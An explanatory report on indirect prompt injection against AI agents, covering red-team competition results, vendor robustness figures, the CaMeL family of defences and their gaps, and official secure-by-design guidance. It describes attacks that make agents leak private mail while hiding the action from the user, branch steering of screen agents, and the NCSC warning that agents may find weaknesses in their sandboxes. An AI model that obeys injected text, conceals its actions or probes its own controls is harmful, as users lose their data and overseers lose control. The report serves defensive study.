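Anthropic tested this combination in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without the safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Attacks on the older Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 6.04% of attempts without safeguards, and a single attack succeeded with auto mode on. The zero for Fable 5.1 is an encouraging result against strong attacks, but the testers had developed those attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

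### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and the organisers later reran the attacks from it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

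In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the participant could write part of one document that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary code usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

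Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given enough attempts, even the lowest rate let participants succeed in many scenarios. In the main part of the competition, they made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Across all the models, attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the email assistant does (4.82%), followed by agents that operate a computer's graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

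Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Participants did not run out of working attacks, as they might have if the models had only a few weaknesses. This counts against defences that depend on attackers giving up.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. The participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they needed to cause, whereas an outsider would have to guess much of this. A few skilled people also contributed a large share of the successes. But each attack had only one turn to work, and a real attacker might send a series of messages that build on each other.

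The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. This test was static, but people had adapted each attack to at least one model. Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of the attacks, while Alibaba's Qwen3 VL followed 53%. Google's models improved between generations, from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 were unusually effective against the other models, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each. A company that uses a less resistant model may therefore face attacks that someone developed against a more resistant one. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a reason to limit what agents can do, in addition to training models to resist attacks.

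More capable models were not clearly safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a science test correlated weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. The developer mattered more than capability, which suggests that resistance depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

### Whether resistance improved in 2026

The clearest improvement is in agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt hijacked the model 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for Mythos Preview in April. By September,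 two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, and the attacker succeeded in two of 14 scenarios.

Most of this progress came from the models rather than the filters, since the rates without safeguards fell sharply. Adding the check on tool results did not change Fable 5.1's rate in this test, but it made more difference in the coding tests, where the models were easier to attack.

Filters also helped older models much more in browser tests. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, safeguards reduced attack success from 80.4% to 7.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview failed in one of 148 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

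Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for comparing newer models from several developers. The version Anthropic reported in September contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The Claude models ran without their protections specific to prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had some.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
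| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of filter.

Small changes to the test greatly affect these numbers. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on this benchmark. The September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks. Anthropic had also changed the setup so that some requests went to an older model.

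Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because they typically do worse on the resulting attacks, which participants often tailored to them. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer. It also means a new model's score is measured before attackers have had much chance to adapt to it.

The coding tests are the best evidence of how much the results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios. It later built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without Anthropic's check on tool results. All four models reasoned before answering.

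| Model | Earlier attacker, no check | Earlier attacker, with check | Stronger attacker, no check | Stronger attacker, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than either Fable model against the earlier attacker, but without the check, the stronger attacker succeeded against it more often than against any of the other three models. In February, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in what VentureBeat called a constrained coding environment. A low attack success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that coding agents are safe from another.

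The check on tool results reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, to about 13%. But with 200 attempts available, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the check. The check would be much more useful against someone who could make only a few attempts.

Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it attacked and had many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target's exact setup. The company still plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

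OpenAI's figures also show that indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker in August 2026. Indirect injection attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time in tests against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions of GPT-5.6.

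*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Sol failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones. If the two sets of tests are comparable, indirect attacks became about a quarter less successful. At a 2.87% failure rate, an attacker would need about 24 independent attempts for an even chance of success. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

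Many products use smaller, cheaper models, which can be much easier to attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across a range of models without defences, as judged by a language model. The rate was 41.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacks still disrupted Haiku's work, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an injection was present.

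### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1's poor results in the coding tests came almost entirely from a safeguard with a different purpose, a classifier that Anthropic runs to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests. When the classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1.

In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

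The classifier routed requests between the two models, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The requests it sent to Opus 4.8 may have contained more effective attacks. But testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem, since users get whichever model the classifier routes them to. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The effect was smaller elsewhere. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 had success rates of 0.06% and 0.07%. In the browser tests without auto mode, answers from older models accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, though those models handled only about 16% of attempts.

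Tests of complete products can find such problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bug bounty, which pays the public to find indirect injections that work on production agents, including the software around the model.

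## Designing agents so that a successful injection can do little harm

A persistent attacker can usually write something that a filter misses. Developers can prepare for this by assuming that an injection will work and limiting what the model can do afterwards.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the user can't search the user's inbox or send messages in the user's name, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

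Applied strictly, this rule would stop the email assistant from doing most of its work. The assistant can have the user's full access as long as it has read only the user's request. Once it opens the plumber's email, it should lose the search and send tools, but it needs the send tool to forward the quote. Developers can solve this by dividing the work between two models, so that the model with the tools never reads the mail.

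### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which builds on this pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and checks each tool call.

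If the user asked the assistant to forward the plumber's quote to the flatmate, CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a program that searches the inbox, has the quarantined model pick out the message with the quote, looks up the flatmate's address and sends the quote there.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the messages in a variable. The planner never sees what the variable contains.
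3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns the number of the one with the quote. If a message tells it to forward the user's private mail, it has no tool for doing so.
4. The interpreter looks up the flatmate in the address book.
5. Before the send tool runs, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

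The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the policy check relies on these tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program is about to call a tool.

In information-flow control, a value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the usual rules in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

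These tags matter when an injection changes the data but not the plan. Suppose a malicious email causes the quarantined model to pick the user's bank statement instead of the quote. The program still sends one message to the flatmate, which a policy that checks only the recipient would allow, but one that also checks who may read the attachment would block.

The flatmate wasn't a recipient of the plumber's email either, so the stricter policy would also stop the real quote. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use for outgoing data allows a message if every recipient may already read the contents, or if the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence. For the second condition, the developer still has to decide which arguments must be trustworthy. If only the recipient must be trustworthy, the policy allows the quote but would also allow the bank statement. If the choice of attachment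 must be trustworthy too, the policy blocks both, because the quarantined model chose the attachment after reading strangers' mail. Asking the user is probably the best option here.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent can follow only the paths in a program the planner writes from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The planner never reads emails, so an email can't add a tool call to the program. Rewording the email to target the planner doesn't help an attacker, though rewording often works against a filter.

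An email can still affect which path the program takes. If the program accepts quotes under $500 and asks the user about anything higher, a dishonest plumber can write $499 so that the program accepts the quote without asking.

CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter will check every tool call against the developer's policies, but this guarantee is only as useful as those policies. Both guarantees assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues make the same assumption for their system, and list jailbreaks, direct injections and malicious tool descriptions as outside its scope. Their system also doesn't cover a model's ordinary mistakes.

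Neither guarantee ensures that the assistant's answers are true. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the quarantined model writes it after reading the attacker's email, so the summary can be false even if every tool call was permitted.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's creators recorded two successful injections in their own tests. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The creators consider this outside CaMeL's threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code counted the quotation as a success for the attacker.

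A planner can also write a program that gives the attacker control. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, one task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any tool call specified in the file, so an injection there worked without altering the program.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how the interpreter tracks data. For example, a program may set a variable only if some secret condition holds. When the condition doesn't hold, the interpreter skips that step and doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the secret. Inserting untrusted text into a longer string could also make the interpreter treat it as trusted. These software faults do not undermine the idea of separating the models, but a company relying on CaMeL's policies should know about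 them. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound.

### How much work the agent can still do

In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half of the ordinary tasks. To find out why it fails to complete tasks, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with and without its policies. They compared it with RANDORI, an agent they built on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. The table gives their results for two models.

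| System | Benign utility, GPT-5.2 | Benign utility, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | Not given | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

The utility figures have margins of error of around 20 points either way, and the attack counts for CaMeL include only the runs that finished. Still, CaMeL completed about half as many tasks with the policies on as with them off, and the policies stopped only the few attacks that separation missed. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the planner would normally have no reason to include. On this evidence, separating the models provides most of the security, and the strictest policies may be worth the drop in completed tasks only for actions like paying money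 or sending private data.

Separation has its own drawback, because the planner commits to a program before it has seen any data. Suppose the plumber says in the email that a revised quote is in a shared folder. An ordinary agent would open the folder, but CaMeL could do so only if its program already included that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such early commitments caused most of their CaMeL agents' failures on ordinary tasks.

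AssetOpsBench tests how well several agents cooperate on industrial maintenance tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL, without any policies, lowered task success on this test by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, possibly because better planners anticipate more of what could happen. Developers also had to document the output format of each tool once, because the planner must write code to process results it hasn't seen.

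CaMeL is also slow. Li and colleagues attribute this to its programs, which are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

Policies take more work to write, and developers have to keep updating them as the product changes. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed rules for each tool can express more than a single rule for the whole system, but the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. If a developer adds a calendar tool to the email assistant and forgets that an invitation can carry private text to outsiders, that text can leak even if the tracking works perfectly.

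Several successors try to recover some of the lost work. RANDORI lets the planner endorse particular data, but only before the agent reads anything from outside. For instance, the planner can state that an amount in an untrusted bill may go to the payment tool. RANDORI also tests its program on an artificial copy of the environment, so it can correct errors without exposing the planner to real data.

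RANDORI completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may account for part of the difference. Both successful attacks on it involved a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked that attack but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. In *APPA* (2026), when a check blocks a call, the system automatically searches for a permitted way to continue, using policy changes that the developer has registered.

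### Six design patterns

Many agents do a narrower job than CaMeL was built for and can use a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current kinds of language model, but argue that developers can secure agents built for specific applications. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six patterns for doing so. Each pattern gives up some of the agent's flexibility so that untrusted text has less influence over its actions.

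| Pattern | What it forbids | What it still allows | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model can't see the results of its actions | Choosing from a fixed list of actions | Sending a customer a link to their last order |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't change the list of planned actions | Using those results to fill in an action's details | Emailing today's schedule to the boss |
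| Map-reduce | A model reading one document can't use tools or affect how other documents are read | Combining restricted answers, such as yes or no, from many documents | Finding this month's invoices |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text | Having a model without tools process the text and return values | Summarising shortlisted job applications |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | Running a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Comparing hotels and booking one |
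| Context-minimisation | The user's prompt can't influence the final answer directly | Using the prompt to choose what to look up, then removing it | Answering questions from a medicine leaflet |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Context-minimisation is mainly for chatbots whose users might be hostile, so it is of little use in the email assistant.

The protection can be strong when the answers have a strict format. In the invoice task, a separate model reads each file and answers yes or no. An attacker can use a malicious file to get a false yes, which they could also get by writing an invoice, but can't make the agent fetch other files. The action-selector pattern is safer still because the model never reads outside data, but the model then loses most of its usefulness for searching or summarising.

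Plan-then-execute leaves a larger gap. An injection in a calendar entry can't change who receives the schedule, but it can rewrite the schedule.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant for email and calendars, like the one that forwards the plumber's quote. They expect a fixed plan or the Dual LLM pattern to make the assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. This seems optimistic, since one of their sample requests is to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, drawn from the user's recent mail.

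Under a fixed plan, a quarantined model could read the email, and the assistant could then search for the requested information and send a reply. But the sender would then choose what the assistant searches for and receive the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could obtain private information this way without changing the plan. The assistant would also need a rule about what that sender may read, or a user would need to check the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough.

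### Sandboxes, allowlists and credentials

If a design pattern fails, other deterministic controls can still limit the damage. One is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces these limits on commands run by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. If an injection causes the agent to run a command that requests a forbidden file, the operating system won't open it.

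Developers can also apply least privilege by replacing a general tool with a narrower one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of the standard `find` command, which searches for files but can also run code on the files it finds. An agent that only needs to search for files should have a tool that can do nothing else.

A network allowlist lets an agent contact only the addresses on the list. It works well for a programming agent that needs only a few documentation sites. But Anthropic warns that a sandbox with any outgoing network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. The email assistant needs a list of approved recipients instead, for the same reason that ClawGuard's network rules left a gap.

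Sandboxes can also leave some tools uncovered. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and any MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Other setups run the whole agent inside the sandbox.

Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. The email assistant might receive an access token that permits only reading mail and expires after ten minutes. Someone who stole the token couldn't use it to send messages or read the next day's mail. Expiry does little against an injection that acts while the token is still valid, so the token's narrow scope matters more.

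These controls can also reveal an attack in progress. David C points out that failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

### Asking the user

No fixed rule can decide every case. For example, forwarding a bank statement is reasonable if it goes to the user's accountant, but the assistant may not know who the accountant is. The usual solution is for the assistant to ask the user before any consequential action, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

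Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think user approval suits an email assistant fairly well on a desktop computer, where the user can read a draft before it goes out. Reviewing a draft through a voice assistant is much harder. Even a careful user could miss private data that an attacker has hidden in a message. They also advise against exempting messages to coworkers from approval, because an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

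People read an agent's permission requests less carefully the more often it asks. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" and uses sandboxing to reduce it. If an action can't reach anything outside the sandbox, the agent can often proceed without asking. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

Information-flow control can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, and Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore judge its drawbacks differently. Earlier studies compared defended and undefended agents that both acted without human approval. In practice, a cautious company would require approval for every consequential action by the undefended agent.

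They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed without human help, and how many approvals it needed across all the tasks it completed. The table gives results for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. FIDES is an earlier Microsoft system that hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planner read a variable in exchange for tighter limits on its later actions. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, also gives the planner the policies, so it can look for a way to complete the task without breaking them.

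| System | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic information-flow control | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the assistant can then do all ten. But a user who endorses a malicious email also authorises everything the assistant does because of it.

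Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without users and assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and reject malicious ones. The results therefore show that a system can ask for approval less often, but not that people will answer more carefully with fewer requests.

### Agents that operate a screen

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what other people have written.

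Most work on a screen is harder to plan in advance. A computer-use agent normally looks at a screenshot before each click, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for the situations it expects. A quarantined vision model then answers questions such as whether the login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

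The programs were much longer than those for email or banking tools, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallback steps that the agent did not use in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system, called CaMeL-NOVA, on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt result. Counting five attempts assumes that something can recognise the successful one. On real tasks, a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

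The claim that the defence improved the performance of a smaller model, UI-TARS, by up to 19% also depends on repeated attempts. CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 of 339 tasks within three attempts but only 51 on the first, while the undefended model had solved about 60. The protected agent also used a separate model for planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

Token use rose moderately, to 1.88 times the undefended agent's. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called the planner again at every step.

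CaMeL-NOVA stops an attacker from adding new steps, but a misleading image can still make the program take the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, the vision model may mistake a lookalike advertisement for something the planner expected, and the program will then click on it. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the result, but attacks got past both defences.

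Policies are also harder to write for clicks on a screen than for an email tool. Ordinary code can check an email's recipient, but a click at certain coordinates might open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is displayed there.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Some companies split work between several agents, and protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one coordinated the task, one read a database of job applicants and one sent notifications. They placed an injection in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

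The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its tags when it moves to another agent. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success averaged 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence, so the separation of channels is better evidence of security than the zero success rate.

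On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 3.2 points more than protecting each agent separately did, and by 0.85 points more for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it can still miss some of the indirect dependencies that Garby and colleagues identified.

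## Secure-by-design practice from planning to operation

Designs like CaMeL protect users only if a company chooses one, tests it and keeps it working after release. Government agencies and standards bodies have published advice on how to do this, and European law is starting to require some of it.

### From CISA's principles to a European standard

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published principles for secure-by-design software. The agencies asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, to be open about flaws and to make security a matter for senior management. Much of the work of securing software had fallen to customers, who had to install patches and change unsafe settings themselves. In November 2023 CISA, the UK's NCSC and agencies from other countries applied the same approach to AI in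 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*.

The European standards organisation ETSI built on those guidelines and on a later UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It released a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes 13 core principles, which expand into 72 trackable principles. They cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Its successor, EN 304 223, is titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

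The standard applies to all kinds of AI systems, so it contains little about agents. The fullest official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The Directorate wrote it with the NCSC, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada and New Zealand.

In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

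### Deciding what the assistant should do

Some jobs don't need a language model. If a user always forwards invoices to an accountant, an ordinary mail rule can forward them, and a prompt injection in an invoice won't affect the rule. ETSI requires a company to assess this kind of question before it creates an AI system. The company has to document the need it wants to meet, the security risks and its plans for reducing them.

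The six agencies are much stricter, advising organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out the email assistant, since an ordinary inbox contains bank statements, medical letters and password reset links. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A company could follow the advice more closely by giving the assistant access to only a folder of tradespeople's quotes, or by letting it draft messages but not send them. Companies already sell assistants that can read a whole inbox, which is far more access than the agencies recommend.

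The company also has to decide how much the assistant may do on its own. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes three settings in the NCSC's August advice. An agent can suggest actions for a person to carry out, act after a person approves each step, or act with no person involved. The more freely it acts, the stronger the other controls need to be.

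One product can use all three settings. The email assistant might search the inbox without asking, request approval before sending a message, and only suggest which emails to delete. The team should record the setting for each action, because the six agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker might want, how they could get it and what would stop them. Mascellino reports that the NCSC advises organisations to cover an AI agent's prompts and tools, and the networks and services it can reach.

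ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and says the analysis should include attacks specific to AI. Its three examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two ways of learning what a model's training data contained. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in this provision, so a team that worked only through the examples would miss indirect prompt injection, the main threat to an email assistant.

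The six agencies recommend using up-to-date lists of known attacks, including those from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks. David C notes that OWASP puts prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list focuses on flaws in language models and may miss attacks that affect only agents. They also refer readers to OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*.

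For each of the assistant's tools, the team can write down the worst thing a stranger's email could make the tool do and the control that would prevent it. If a filter is the only control listed for the send tool, the team has found a weakness.

Read-only tools also belong in the threat model. Heaton points out that an agent with no permission to change anything can still leak data if it can see private information, read outside content and make outgoing connections. Opening a web page sends a request to a server, and that request can carry data or trigger an action such as a password reset.

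Developers need to update the document as the product changes. ETSI requires a new analysis whenever a company adds or changes a setting, so adding a calendar tool to the assistant would call for one. Developers also have to manage the risk from abilities the product doesn't use. If the assistant only needs to read text but its model can also interpret images, an attacker could also use the images in an email to attack it.

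### Setting the limits on access

David C advises designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The official guidance leaves developers to choose between CaMeL and simpler patterns, but it covers access in detail.

According to Heaton, the NCSC asks organisations to set boundaries on where an agent's code runs, what it can do on that machine, which networks it can reach, which credentials it can use and which data it can see. For networks, there are four levels:

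1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The email assistant needs level 2 because it has to reach the mail server. Heaton describes an approved list as the control that closes the route for leaks, but this assistant would still need a rule about recipients, as it would with ClawGuard.

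The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials. If the assistant logs in as the user, the mail server's records may not show which of them sent a message. If the assistant has its own account, staff can trace its actions and disable that account without locking the user out.

The six agencies recommend checking permissions every time the agent acts. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses the agent to reach customer accounts, because the agent still relies on the start-up check. The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own permissions.

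These decisions should produce an inventory of the assistant's accounts, tokens and permissions, with a reason for each. ETSI allows only the permissions the system needs to function and requires a risk assessment for them.

Even a good sandbox may have faults. The NCSC warns that agents might discover weaknesses in the controls around them, and Heaton concludes that a single layer of sandboxing is not enough for high-stakes work.

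### Checking components from other suppliers

The email assistant may depend on one company's model, another's PDF reader and a third's firewall. ETSI requires a security risk assessment for each external component and an inventory of everything the system relies on. If an operator chooses a poorly documented component, it must justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that no other supplier offers that kind of component. It must also add controls to reduce the risk and share the justification with users.

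A company can't rely entirely on the supplier's test results. ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

Tools need similar care, because an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate tool's. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools that specifies the version of each. They also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format without persuasive language, since agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

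The same checks apply to the firewall. Its makers may stop maintaining it, as LLM Guard's makers did. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for security risks, particularly where updates are unavailable.

### Testing before release

Under ETSI's standard, the developer tests the system before supplying it, and the operator tests it again before putting it into use. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version and retesting it. This is sensible because changing one safeguard can weaken another, as happened when Anthropic's classifier passed requests to an older model.

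The standard sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't require attacks to adapt to the defence. A company could therefore run a list of old injections, report a success rate near zero and satisfy the wording. As the adaptive tests showed, that result would be a poor guide to how the assistant would fare against a persistent attacker. A more useful test report would give the number of attempts, describe how the attackers adapted, and identify the versions of the model, filter and policies.

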